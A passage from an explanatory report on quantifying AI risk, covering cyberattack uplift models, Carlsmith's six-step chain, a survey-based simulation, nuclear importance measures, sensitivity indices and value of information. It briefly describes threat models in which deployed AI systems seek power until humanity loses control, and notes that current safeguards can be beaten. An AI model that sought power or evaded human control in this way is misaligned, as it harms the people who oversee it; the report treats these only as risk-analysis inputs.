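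Murray and colleagues had also tested the simulated experts before relying on them. When they mapped two benchmarks for the same skill to the same factor, the resulting estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This shows that the estimates were consistent, but not that they were accurate. To test the method's accuracy, the team hopes to publish predictions before controlled experiments that compare attackers with and without AI.

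### What the cyber ranges leave out

The ranges cover uncertainty about the inputs to nine fixed formulas, but not about the formulas themselves. Murray and colleagues treat each attack step as either a success or a failure, although a clumsy break-in may succeed and still make later steps harder. They also do not model how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, because current safeguards can be beaten. In the illustrative model, this would mean setting s to 1.

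The largest gap is completeness, or whether a model includes every route to the outcome. Analysts who build networks of causes normally add a **leak term**, a small probability that the outcome happens by some route missing from the model. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. They also preferred attacks with a historical record, because they judged that entirely new kinds would probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That assumption is reasonable for one year but would be a poor one over ten.

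Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions because of these gaps and the tail and independence problems they acknowledge. They still recommend the results for relative comparisons, such as which risks to address first. Those comparisons are sound only if the errors are similar across scenarios, and the two scenarios in which risk appeared to fall suggest that they are not always similar.

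### Bands instead of distributions

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that for new or very rare events without historical data, an assessor should estimate likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. A precise probability would imply evidence that does not exist. They compare the bands to probability bounds analysis, the method behind p-boxes. Severity levels run from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a matrix combines severity and likelihood into ten risk levels.

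One suggested method estimates likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the AI system has a capability, that someone misuses the capability if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. Multiplying ranges quickly widens the uncertainty. If the first probability is between 10% and 100% and the other two are each between 1% and 10%, the product ranges from 0.001% to 1%, a span of three orders of magnitude.

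A single band can be too narrow to cover an assessor's uncertainty. In the illustrative model, the 90% interval for r runs from about 0.0004 to 0.23 serious incidents a year. Even the best-placed band one order of magnitude wide, from about 0.003 to 0.03, has only about a 45% chance of containing the true rate. Assessors could avoid this problem by reporting the lowest and highest plausible bands, which would still require much less of experts than a full distribution for every input.

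Wisakanto and colleagues pay more attention than the cyber study to what a model might miss. Their assessors search systematically for hazards, starting from an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, and document the assumptions behind each estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues also doubt that an AI system has a fixed failure rate, because the system can change through further training and can itself find new ways to fail. For unforeseen risks, they recommend leaving an ample buffer in the assessed level. The buffer's size cannot be calculated, but it avoids implying that the list of scenarios is complete, as a leak term of zero does.

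### Chains of conditional probabilities

Models of existential risk from AI often have no rates at all. The best known is a chain that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out in 2021. Catastrophe before 2070 requires that six things happen:

1. People become able to build advanced AI systems that plan and act in the world.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems that behave as intended are much harder to build than attractive but flawed ones.
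4. Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways.
5. This grows until humanity permanently loses control.
6. The loss of control is an existential catastrophe.

In Carlsmith's model, each step has a single probability, which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gave about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to about 10%.

The product of six probabilities is very sensitive to small changes that affect them all. Six steps at 61% each multiply to about 5%, and six at 68% multiply to about 10%. Carlsmith explored some alternative values but did not carry a probability distribution through the calculation, so each of his probabilities combines his own doubts with whatever he attributes to chance.

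Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe several "survival stories", or ways humanity might avoid destruction by AI. Each story acts as a layer of protection, and catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. If there are four stories and each has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Grossi objects that this result depends on how many layers there are and whether they are independent. If some layers exist only when others do, a model may count four layers when there are really only two, and the risk is then 25%. The risk would also be higher if all the layers shared an unknown failure rate, as it is for safeguards of the same design.

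One attempt to put distributions into Carlsmith's chain used only a survey and a spreadsheet. The MTAIR project, which models arguments about AI risk, later built an interactive version of the chain in Analytica, a program that can carry distributions through a diagram of linked quantities.

### "Dissolving" the average

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is an essay written for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that estimated a 15% probability of catastrophe if advanced AI is invented. The essay surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert, and asked them for a probability at each step of a modified chain. The chain assumes that advanced AI is invented and covers only systems that escape human control.

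| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Average, all 42 | Average, 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use advanced AI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems much harder to build than flawed ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AI meets situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| This grows until humanity is disempowered | 57.0% | 75.9% |
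| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct estimate of the whole risk | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The author then borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 to study why humanity has seen no alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, the simulation picks one respondent's answer at random, then multiplies the six answers together. Over 5,000 repetitions, the geometric mean of the results was about 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7% in the table. About half the results were below 3%, which the Future Fund had said was low enough to change its plans, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher.

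The distribution has this shape because the answers are multiplied, so a single low answer makes the whole product low even if the others are high. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give a product of about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% does not raise it. The author concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but that if we do not, the risk may be much higher than the average suggests.

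The pattern held up in several checks. Among the self-described experts, 35% to 40% of results were below 3%. Merging steps that might be hard to separate, which left four, barely changed the geometric mean but made extremely low results rarer. Starting instead from Carlsmith's own figures and varying each by at most 1% gave results close to the single-number answer, as expected when the inputs have almost no uncertainty.

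### Objections and replies

The simulation draws the six answers independently, so it may combine one person's optimism about building safe systems with another's pessimism about controlling unsafe ones, even if people who are optimistic on one question tend to be optimistic on the others. This lowers the arithmetic mean of the results, as does picking a new expert for each of n, s and f.

The essay's author acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle" when answers are correlated, and later tested this by multiplying each respondent's own answers together. The arithmetic mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. The author thought an error of this size tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. That defence supports the claim that a typical result is low, but not the estimate of expected risk, which nearly doubled. Murray and colleagues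 avoid the problem by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time.

The arithmetic mean of a product of independent draws equals the product of their arithmetic means, so drawing independently does not by itself lower the expected risk. The simulation's 9.6% should therefore match the product of the average answers. The table's product is 18.7%, probably because it multiplies averages of odds, which are higher than ordinary averages when most answers are high and a few are very low. If so, part of the essay's drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from changing the type of average, not from including uncertainty.

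Another objection is that a chain gives the probability of catastrophe by only one route, so the total probability can only be equal or higher. If the chain gives 5%, and there is also a 5% chance of catastrophe by some other route when the chain breaks, the total is nearly 10%. Dividing a story into more steps can also lower the product if people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. The check with four steps partly addresses this problem, but it does not account for missing routes. The essay's author also warned that the chain treats advanced AI as a single system. Controlling one system does not guarantee control of the next, so the model could be badly wrong.

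The most debated question was which average to use. For a bet on one event, a person who accepts the distribution should use the arithmetic mean, so critics took the arithmetic mean of 9.6%, not the geometric mean of 1.6%, as the simulation's estimate of the risk. A single answer of 0% would also reduce the geometric mean to zero, which is one reason the author changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%. The reply was that any single number hides the difference between a low-risk world and a high-risk one. If the two call for different policies, money spent finding out which one we live in may be worth more than a policy designed for the average. The survey answers suggest starting with the probability that humanity could contain a hostile AI system, which did much to separate low-risk results from high-risk ones in the simulations.

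This reply depends on the simulated "worlds" corresponding to something real, which is doubtful. A respondent who gives 60% for a step has already averaged over the possibilities they can imagine. The spread between respondents shows how much 42 people disagree, and combining their answers in a simulation does not turn that disagreement into a distribution over facts. On Pearl's view, the claim that there is a 50% chance of living in a low-risk world needs conditions that someone could name and ideally check, such as a technical result on whether people can contain a hostile system. Without such conditions, "low-risk world" only means that the simulation happened to pick an optimistic set of respondents' opinions. The author came close to conceding this by naming the assumption that the survey gives a reliable distribution as the weakest element of the argument.

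### The uncertainty each model includes

| Model | Chance variation in outcomes | Doubt about inputs | Doubt about the model's form | Routes left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, cyber study | Left out; the result is an average | A distribution for each factor and a mixture of experts | Described, not in the range | Leak term of zero |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Blended into the likelihood | Coarse bands | Assumptions documented | Systematic search and a buffer |
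| Carlsmith | Blended into each probability | Blended into each probability, with some alternative values | One chain | Not included |
| *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* | Blended into each answer | Disagreement between respondents | A check with four steps | Not included |

Carlsmith's chain of probabilities blends the two kinds of uncertainty, but this matters little for the question he asked. A catastrophe by 2070 either happens or does not, and his probabilities cover the whole period, so there is no need to decide whether a yearly risk accumulates. A second simulation loop would help the cyber study more. The study's simulation already supplies the unknown rates, and for the rarer scenarios, a formula for the yearly number of attacks would convert those rates into the chance of at least one success.

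## Which inputs drive the risk, and which drive the uncertainty?

An input can be vital to safety and still add nothing to the uncertainty. Suppose the company in the illustrative model learned that s, the share of attempts that get past its safeguards, is exactly 2.7%. Then s would no longer widen the range for r, the number of serious incidents per year, but r would still be about 38 times higher without the safeguards. An **importance measure** expresses how much a step contributes to the level of risk, which helps engineers decide what to protect. Analysts deciding what to study use a **sensitivity measure**, which expresses how much an input contributes to the spread of the result.

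### Measures for the level of risk

Nuclear engineers vary the probability X of one event, such as a pump failing, and hold the rest of the model fixed. The total risk is then a straight line in X:

R = aX + b

Here aX is the risk from all the combinations of events that include this one, and b is the risk from all the others. The four standard measures can be calculated from a, b and X.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
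|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | a | Risk if the event is certain, minus risk if it is impossible |
| Fussell–Vesely | aX ÷ (aX + b) | Share of the risk that involves the event |
| Risk achievement worth | (a + b) ÷ (aX + b) | Factor by which the risk rises if the event is certain |
| Risk reduction worth | (aX + b) ÷ b | Factor by which the risk falls if the event is impossible |

Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, recommended risk reduction worth for choosing improvements and risk achievement worth for deciding which parts of a plant most need maintenance. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, suggest starting with rough estimates and then looking for better data on the events that rank highest on the Birnbaum measure, which dates from 1969. They add that the measure may have a weakness: it ignores the event's own probability,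 so a disastrous failure that almost never happens can rank first.

In the illustrative model, r = n × s × f, every step is necessary, so b is 0. Every input therefore has a Fussell–Vesely importance of 1 and an infinite risk reduction worth. Neither measure can rank the inputs, which are in one sense equally important, because a 10% cut in any of them cuts r by 10%.

Risk achievement worth does differ between inputs. With b = 0 it is 1/X, which at the mean values is about 38 for s and 12 for f. The mean of r would rise from 0.06 to about 2.3 serious incidents a year if every attempt got past the safeguards, and to about 0.76 if every bypass caused serious harm. The safeguards therefore reduce risk more than the difficulty of causing harm does. The measure does not apply to n, which is a number of attempts per year rather than a probability that could be set to 1.

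Fussell–Vesely becomes useful once there is more than one route to harm. Suppose thieves copy the system and run it without safeguards. This adds 0.25 attempts a year that need only the last step, f, to succeed, and the mean of r rises to about 0.08. Fussell–Vesely is still 100% for f, because both routes depend on it, but falls to 75% for s. Risk reduction worth for s is about 4, so perfect safeguards would still leave a quarter of the risk.

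### How nuclear practice uses them

American reactor operators may relax special requirements, such as extra testing, for equipment that matters little to safety. NEI, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, drafted a guideline for deciding which equipment qualifies. A component is a candidate for the safety-significant group if it meets any of three criteria:

- its Fussell–Vesely values, summed over all the ways it can fail, exceed 0.005
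- its highest risk achievement worth exceeds 2
- the joint failure of several similar components, itself included, has a risk achievement worth above 20

In NEI's example, a valve has a summed Fussell–Vesely value of about 0.011 and a highest risk achievement worth of 1.7, and the joint failure of the valve and its two twins has a risk achievement worth of 54. The valve meets the first and third criteria but not the second, and meeting one is enough to count as safety-significant. If a component meets none, the analyst sets all human-error probabilities to their 95th percentiles and then to their 5th, and does the same for joint failures. A panel of experts then reviews the result. A draft NRC guide adopted this process for sorting equipment into four safety classes.

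*Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), by the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, describes the limits of such rankings. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and nobody knew how they related to the frequency of reactor accidents. Gaps in the risk model distort every value, and components that look unimportant one at a time may matter as a group. The two filters of the same design, considered earlier, show how large this group effect can be. The mean chance of getting past both would rise about sevenfold if one filter failed completely and about 250-fold if both did.

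Relative measures can also mislead when a system changes. Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, consider a pipe with one valve and one pump. Adding a second valve and pump in parallel cuts the probability that the system fails from about 1% to 0.002%. The pipe itself has not changed, but its Fussell–Vesely value jumps from 0.001 to 0.47 and its risk achievement worth from 99 to about 47,000, because it now accounts for much more of a much smaller risk. Its Birnbaum value stays at 1. The two measures are also tied together:

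risk achievement worth ≈ 1 + Fussell–Vesely × (1/X − 1)

An analyst who knows X and either measure can calculate the other, so reporting both adds no information. Laitonen and Niemelä prefer to plot each event's Birnbaum value against its probability. For an AI company, the horizontal axis would show how often a safeguard fails, and the vertical axis would show how much harm would follow if it always failed.

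### Measures for the spread

The simplest check on uncertainty is to change an input and rerun the model. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Reactor Safety Study* (Parkinson, Rasmussen and Hinkle, 1979) varied the failure probabilities in the 1975 study to find the significant contributors to risk. A **tornado chart** shows the results of such a check. For each input, the analyst moves it from its 5th to its 95th percentile, holds the others at their medians, and draws a bar for the range of results, with the longest bar at the top.

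In the illustrative model, r ranges from 0.0025 to 0.04 when only n varies, from 0.001 to 0.1 when only s varies, and from 0.002 to 0.05 when only f varies. The chart is easy to read, but no bar reaches 0.23, the 95th percentile of r, because each bar shows the effect of varying only one input.

A simulation moves them all at once. One way to use its output is **rank correlation**. The analyst ranks the N draws of an input from lowest to highest, does the same for the results, and calculates

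ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² ÷ (N(N² − 1))

where d is the difference between the two ranks in a draw. A value of 1 means that the input and the result always rise together. For the illustrative model, the correlations with r are about 0.43 for n, 0.72 for s and 0.50 for f. The measure fails when an input does harm at both extremes, since the two halves cancel out.

**Sobol' indices** divide up the variance of the result Y, whatever the form of the relationship. Each input Xᵢ has two:

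- first-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)
- total index: Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] ÷ Var(Y)

The first-order index is the share of the variance that the analyst can expect to remove by learning Xᵢ alone. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, after learning all the other inputs. If the inputs are independent, the difference between the two indices comes from interactions, as *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) explains. One of the test functions in *Quantile based global sensitivity measures* (2016) has an input with a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.244. Learning that input alone would not reduce the expected variance, but the input still affects the output through its interactions with others.

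The inputs don't interact in ln r because it is a sum, so both indices equal each input's share of the variance, which is 20% for n, 54% for s and 26% for f. The 95th percentile of r is about 23 times its median. Learning s exactly would cut that ratio to about 8, compared with 15 for f and 17 for n.

For r itself, the first-order indices are 3%, 17% and 4%, and the total indices are 52%, 88% and 63%. Resetting impossible values of s and f to 1 changes none of these by more than three percentage points. Most of the variance of r comes from rare draws in which several inputs are high together, so learning one input removes little of it. The same model can therefore lead one report to say that s explains 54% of the variance, using the logarithm of r, and another to say 17%, using r. The logarithm is more useful for judging the order of magnitude of the risk, and r is more useful when the main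 concern is the worst cases.

**Borgonovo's delta** avoids the choice of scale. It compares the whole distribution of the result before and after the analyst learns an input:

δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ | p(y) − p(y | Xᵢ) | dy ]

The integral is the area between the two probability curves, and E averages over the possible values of Xᵢ. Delta is 0 if learning the input would change nothing, and it cannot exceed 1. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) shows that such measures keep their value when an analyst replaces a quantity with its logarithm, whereas Sobol' indices do so only under a change of units or a constant shift. A more general version in *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) also covers whole-number results, such as incident counts.

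Delta is harder to interpret because its values do not add up to 100%. In another test function from *Quantile based global sensitivity measures*, four equally important inputs each have a Sobol' index of 0.25 and a delta of 0.197. The table shows the results for the illustrative model.

| Measure | n | s | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado bar, top ÷ bottom | 16 | 100 | 25 |
| Rank correlation with r | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
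| Share of the variance of ln r | 20% | 54% | 26% |
| First-order Sobol' index for r | 3% | 17% | 4% |
| Total Sobol' index for r | 52% | 88% | 63% |
| Borgonovo's delta | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

All six measures rank the inputs in the same order here, but they might not in a less regular model. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) complain in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* that analysts usually pick the measure they know or the one their field traditionally uses, although each defines "important" differently.

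### What the cyber study found

Murray and colleagues ranked the four factors in their nine cyberattack scenarios in two ways. The first ranking concerns how much of the *increase* in risk due to AI each factor explains. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a total among contributors by averaging each one's effect over every order in which they could be added. Because the model multiplies its factors, they worked with logarithms, and each factor's share is then simple to calculate:

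share = ln(mean with AI ÷ mean without AI) ÷ sum of the absolute values of these logarithms

If AI doubled the number of attackers, raised attempts per attacker by 20%, raised the chance of success by 50% and left damage unchanged, the number of attackers would account for 54% of the increase in log risk, attempts per attacker for 14%, the chance of success for 32% and damage for 0%.

No single factor contributed the most in every scenario. A factor that explained most of the change in one scenario could be insignificant or even negative in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought that more attempts would attract the police. Five steps of an attack, including breaking in and running malicious code, tended to matter most, but not consistently.

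Two features of the method weaken this result. The shares add up to 100% in every scenario, whether AI raises the risk by 5% or tenfold, so an input can have a large share of a very small increase. Several of the negative shares also come partly from the simulated experts' tendency to narrow skewed ranges, which had made the total risk appear to fall in two scenarios.

The second ranking orders the factors by their contribution to uncertainty, measured with Borgonovo's delta. Learning the value of any one factor would leave the distribution of total risk largely unexplained, and Murray and colleagues conclude that all four contribute about equally. They also propose using risk models to direct new evaluations towards the largest sources of uncertainty. If the four factors do contribute equally, the model can't be used this way at this level of detail.

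But the equality may come from the inputs. Eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts, and quantities might have dominated with a human panel, which disagrees more about them. The capped damage distributions also allow little uncertainty about extreme losses. And because each simulation run takes all its factors from one expert, knowing one factor gives a clue to which expert the run used, and so to the other three factors. Each factor's delta may therefore partly reflect the effects of the others.

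The study also fixed some inputs, such as attackers' access to the AI system, which it assumed was full. A fixed input has a delta of exactly zero. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker obtains unrestricted access, which will matter more as safeguards improve. In the illustrative model, the similar parameter s accounts for more than half the uncertainty.

### When inputs move together

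Sobol' indices are hard to interpret when inputs are correlated. In the illustrative model, suppose the logarithms of n, s and f have pairwise correlations of 0.5.

| Share of the variance of ln r | n | s | f | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, either index | 20% | 54% | 26% | 100% |
| Correlated, first-order index | 59% | 76% | 63% | 198% |
| Correlated, total index | 7% | 19% | 9% | 35% |
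| Correlated, Shapley value | 27% | 42% | 31% | 100% |

Learning s alone would now remove 76% of the variance, because it would also reveal a good deal about n and f. If the analyst already knew n and f, learning s would remove only the remaining 19%. Which figure is useful depends on what the analyst will know when the study of s begins.

Shapley values average over the possible orders of learning the inputs, so they always add up to 100%, but they can behave oddly when inputs are correlated. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) analyzes a model with two lognormal inputs. As their correlation grows, the relative importance of one input generally rises and then, at some high correlation, drops quickly to one half. At full correlation the two inputs carry the same information, so an equal split is the only fair one, but it might lead an analyst to commission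 two studies when one would be enough.

*Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities* (2019) points out that Borgonovo's delta does not require the inputs to be independent. But an input's delta also reflects what its value implies about the other inputs if they are correlated. When the analyst knows why inputs are correlated, ranking their common cause is more informative than any of these measures.

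### Rankings that follow the ranges

A sensitivity measure depends on the experts' ranges as well as on the model. Suppose the expert on safeguards had been more confident and had given s a 90% interval of 0.0033 to 0.03 instead of 0.001 to 0.1, with the same median. The share of ln r's variance due to s would fall from 54% to 21%, while f would rise to 45% and n to 34%, so s would drop from first to last. Since experts' ranges are usually too narrow, the ranking tends to place the inputs with the most overconfident experts too low.

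Importance measures also depend on the interval chosen. The narrower interval lowers the mean of s from 2.7% to about 1.25%, which raises the risk achievement worth of s from 38 to 80.

*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* develops a way to test how much the indices depend on the input distributions, and notes that the order of the inputs may hold even when the indices change. An analyst without special software can recalculate the ranking with each expert's ranges in turn, or with every range widened by the same factor. The widening needs to be justified, though. When one version of NEI's guideline raised failure rates by a factor of five as a check, the NRC's advisers found the justification weak and asked for a proper uncertainty analysis where possible.

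### Chance in the ranking

Simulating the number of incidents next year, instead of the rate r, adds another input, the random draw that turns the rate into a count. In the illustrative model, this draw has a total Sobol' index of about a third. If attempts were 100 times rarer, its index would be about 98%. A chart of the indices would then show chance as the main source of uncertainty and make n, s and f look hardly worth studying. The chart would be correct but useless for planning research, because no study can reduce the randomness of the draw.

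Straub and colleagues recommend averaging over the aleatory inputs first and ranking only the epistemic ones. For a levee, the highest water level it will face is aleatory, while its strength and the parameters of the water-level distribution are epistemic and stay in the ranking. In the illustrative model, the procedure replaces the count of incidents with its average for given values of n, s and f, which is r. This removes the 98%, and s ranks first again.

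Averaging over the harm is valid if the decision-maker's loss is proportional to the harm. A company that one serious incident would bankrupt loses nothing more from a second, so it should calculate the chance of at least one incident at each rate and rank the inputs by their effect on that chance. Neither ranking shows whether learning an input's value would change what the company does, because that depends on the options open to it.

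### Blind spots shared by every measure

A measure can rank only what the model contains and allows to vary. If the illustrative model leaves out theft, theft does not appear in the tornado chart. If the model assumes that attempts are independent, no index shows how much the estimate depends on that assumption.

Weak testing may be the most serious case for AI. The cyber study infers attackers' abilities from the same two benchmarks in all nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks measure capabilities imperfectly, but the Borgonovo chart leaves out this uncertainty. If testers fail to draw out everything an AI system can do, the study is likely to underestimate the risk in all nine scenarios. AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview were still improving when the testers reached their spending limit, so this concern is realistic.

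Suppose the illustrative model includes a 30% chance that tests failed to reveal some of the system's abilities. If they did fail, n and f are each three times higher than the analyst believes. This uncertainty would account for about 22% of the variance of ln r, a larger share than any other source except s, and would raise the mean of r from 0.06 to about 0.21 serious incidents a year.

The problem is worse when an analyst adds up scenarios. Suppose nine scenarios have the same mean, and each has a standard deviation equal to that mean. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is only a third of its mean. If one shared cause produces all the errors, they don't cancel, and the standard deviation of the total equals its mean. Separate charts for each scenario don't show which case applies.

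The structure of the cyber study's models allows for part of this doubt. The benchmark score is the root of each model, so changing it changes every factor that depends on it. The team fixed the score, but Murray and colleagues note that an analyst could give it a distribution instead. If each run drew one score and used it in all nine scenarios, a draw above the fixed score would raise all nine risk estimates together, and the score would appear in the ranking like any other input. This would not help if the benchmarks measure the wrong skills. In that case, the analyst has to do what NEI requires for human error, which is to set the suspect assumption to a pessimistic value everywhere at once, rerun the model, and check whether the inputs that looked unimportant still do.

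## Which evaluations and studies are worth their cost?

A study of the input that contributes most to the spread may still be a waste of money if the company would make the same choice whatever the study found. The **value of information** is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. The engineer Ronald Howard set out the theory in a 1966 paper, reprinted by Howard and Matheson (1984) in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He was responding to Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures the information in a message only by how improbable the message is. News of losing everything on the stock market and news of having whale steak for supper carry the same amount of information in Shannon's sense if the two events are equally likely. Howard objected that a measure that leaves out consequences cannot show how much an uncertainty matters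 to a decision-maker.

Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal the true value of an unknown quantity for a fee. A decision-maker should pay at most the expected improvement in the result from knowing the answer. If every possible answer would lead to the same choice, the fee should be zero. No real study can reveal more about the quantity than the clairvoyant, so the maximum fee is also an upper limit on what a study of it is worth. Howard compared the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, the theoretical ideal that engineers use to judge real heat engines.

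### Three measures

Let L(a, x) be the loss if the decision-maker takes action a and the unknown inputs have values x. The best choice without further information has an expected loss of minₐ E[L(a, x)]. Each measure is this loss minus the expected loss if the decision-maker learns something before choosing.

- expected value of perfect information: EVPI = minₐ E[L(a, x)] − E[minₐ L(a, x)]
- expected value of partial perfect information, about one input xᵢ: EVPPI = minₐ E[L(a, x)] − E[minₐ E[L(a, x) | xᵢ]]
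- expected value of sample information, from a study with results z: EVSI = minₐ E[L(a, x)] − E[minₐ E[L(a, x) | z]]

### The safeguard decision

Suppose each serious incident in the illustrative model costs $100 million, and the company can buy an extra safeguard for $4 million a year that prevents 90% of incidents. The mean of r is 0.061 serious incidents a year, so the expected cost without the safeguard is about $6.1 million a year. With it, the expected cost is $4 million plus a tenth of $6.1 million, or about $4.6 million a year, so the company should buy it.

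The safeguard saves 90r million dollars a year in incident costs, so it pays for itself only if r is above 4/90, or about 0.044. There is a 78% chance that r is lower, in which case the company loses money on the safeguard. It buys the safeguard anyway because incidents would cost so much in the unlikely event that r is high. If the company knew r exactly, it could skip the safeguard whenever r was below 0.044, saving about $3.1 million a year on average in those cases. The EVPI is therefore 0.78 × 3.1, or about $2.4 million a year.

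A forecast of next year's incidents that included the part due to chance would be worth more. It would save the company about $3.8 million a year on average, because the company would buy the safeguard only in the 4.4% of years with an incident. No study can provide such a forecast, so Straub and colleagues recommend reporting the lower figure. They call it the expected value of the perfect model because it assumes that the analyst has removed all the epistemic uncertainty but none of the aleatory uncertainty.

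The same calculation for one input at a time gives the EVPPI. To find the value of knowing s, for example, the analyst averages over n and f at each possible s. The company should then skip the safeguard if s is below about 1.9%. The last column shows how much value knowing each input adds if the company already knows the inputs in the rows above.

| Input | Value if learned alone, per year | Value if learned after those above, per year |
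|---|---|---|
| s, chance of getting past safeguards | $1.75 million | $1.75 million |
| f, chance that a bypass causes serious harm | $1.1 million | $0.4 million |
| n, attempts per year | $0.9 million | $0.2 million |
| Sum | $3.8 million | $2.4 million |

The separate values add up to more than the value of knowing everything, because the most the company can save by learning any of the three is the cost of the same safeguard. Once the company learns that s is low and the safeguard is unnecessary, learning that f is also low saves nothing more.

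Two pieces of information can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In Howard's example, a company is bidding for a contract. Its cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. Without further information, the best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing the cost would add 1/96 and knowing the rival bid would add 27/96, a sum of 28/96. Knowing both would add 29/96, because the company could then win the contract whenever it was profitable and never lose money.

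### The same uncertainty at different prices

The value of a study depends on the options as well as on the uncertainty. In the table, only the safeguard's price changes, and the 90% interval for r is 0.0004 to 0.23 in every row.

| Safeguard's price per year | Best choice without a study | Chance that knowing r would change it | EVPI per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | Buy | 12% | $0.006 million |
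| $1 million | Buy | 52% | $0.34 million |
| $4 million | Buy | 78% | $2.4 million |
| $20 million | Do not buy | 5% | $2.3 million |

If the safeguard costs $0.1 million, perfect knowledge of the rate is worth about $6,000 a year, even though the rate is uncertain by a factor of more than 500. This is because buying the safeguard is almost certainly the right choice, and if it is wrong, the company wastes at most $0.1 million. The EVPI is highest, at about $3.6 million, when the safeguard costs about $5.5 million, because buying and not buying are then equally good on average.

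The study has similar values in the last two rows because the chance of changing the decision and the size of the gain offset each other. At $4 million, the study would probably change the decision, but the gain would be modest. At $20 million, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of changing the decision, but would save about $45 million a year if it did.

The safeguard's price also affects whether the values of knowing each input overlap. At $1 million, knowing only s, f or n would be worth $0.15 million, $0.03 million or $0.01 million respectively. These add up to $0.19 million, well below the $0.34 million for knowing all three. One low input is seldom enough to justify giving up such a cheap safeguard, but several together may be.

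### What a real study is worth

For an AI company, a study of s might be a series of realistic test attacks, a study of f might be a trial like the one in which novices did laboratory work with and without AI, and a study of n might involve monitoring criminal forums. All three give imperfect answers. The table shows the EVSI of a study of s, assuming that its estimate has a lognormal error and that the safeguard costs $4 million.

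| Study's estimate of s is within this factor of the truth 90% of the time | Value per year |
|---|---|
| 100 | $0.55 million |
| 10 | $1.1 million |
| 3 | $1.55 million |
| Exact | $1.75 million |

Even a crude study captures much of the value, and extra precision soon costs more than it is worth. Reducing the uncertainty in the estimate from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3 is worth about $0.4 million a year, so the company should not spend more than $0.4 million on doing so unless the results will stay valid for several years.

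The company can also save money by running only enough tests to learn whether s is above or below the 1.9% threshold. By the rule of three, about 155 realistic test attacks without a success would put the 95% upper limit at that threshold. Ten thousand attacks would measure s far more precisely but would rarely lead to a different choice.

Most risk models have no simple formula for the EVSI. Straub and colleagues recommend a method that reuses the draws from an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation:

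1. For each draw of the inputs, simulate the data that the study would produce if those inputs were true.
2. For each action, fit a smooth curve that predicts the loss from the simulated data.
3. For each simulated dataset, choose the action with the lowest predicted loss.
4. Average the actual losses from these choices and subtract the result from the expected loss without the study.

The method needs no extra runs of the risk model, but the analyst must be able to state the probability of each result for any input values.

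Companies can also run studies in sequence and stop when the next one is not worth its cost. After an exact study of s, a study of f is worth at most $0.4 million a year, down from $1.1 million. Agrell and Dahl formulate the general problem for engineering structures, with each experiment allowed to depend on the results of earlier ones. Finding the best complete sequence is hard, so their numerical method looks only one experiment ahead. This could miss studies that are useful only in combination, like those at the $1 million price. They aim to estimate a failure probability as well as possible within a budget, but a company that only needs to know whether the probability is below a limit could stop earlier.

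### Ranking inputs by their effect on the decision

The EVPPI can also serve as a sensitivity measure. Felli and Hazen proposed this in the late 1990s, and medical researchers have done most of the work on it since. Straub and colleagues argue that engineers should use it too, because it has an absolute meaning. It is more useful for a manager to know that learning s is worth up to $1.75 million a year than to know that s ranks first.

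The motivating case is the choice between three possible Swiss sites for a nuclear waste repository. One criterion is the probability that erosion will expose the waste within a million years. Some geological factors may strongly affect this probability without changing which site is best. Others with smaller effects may be more likely to change the choice, and so deserve more study.

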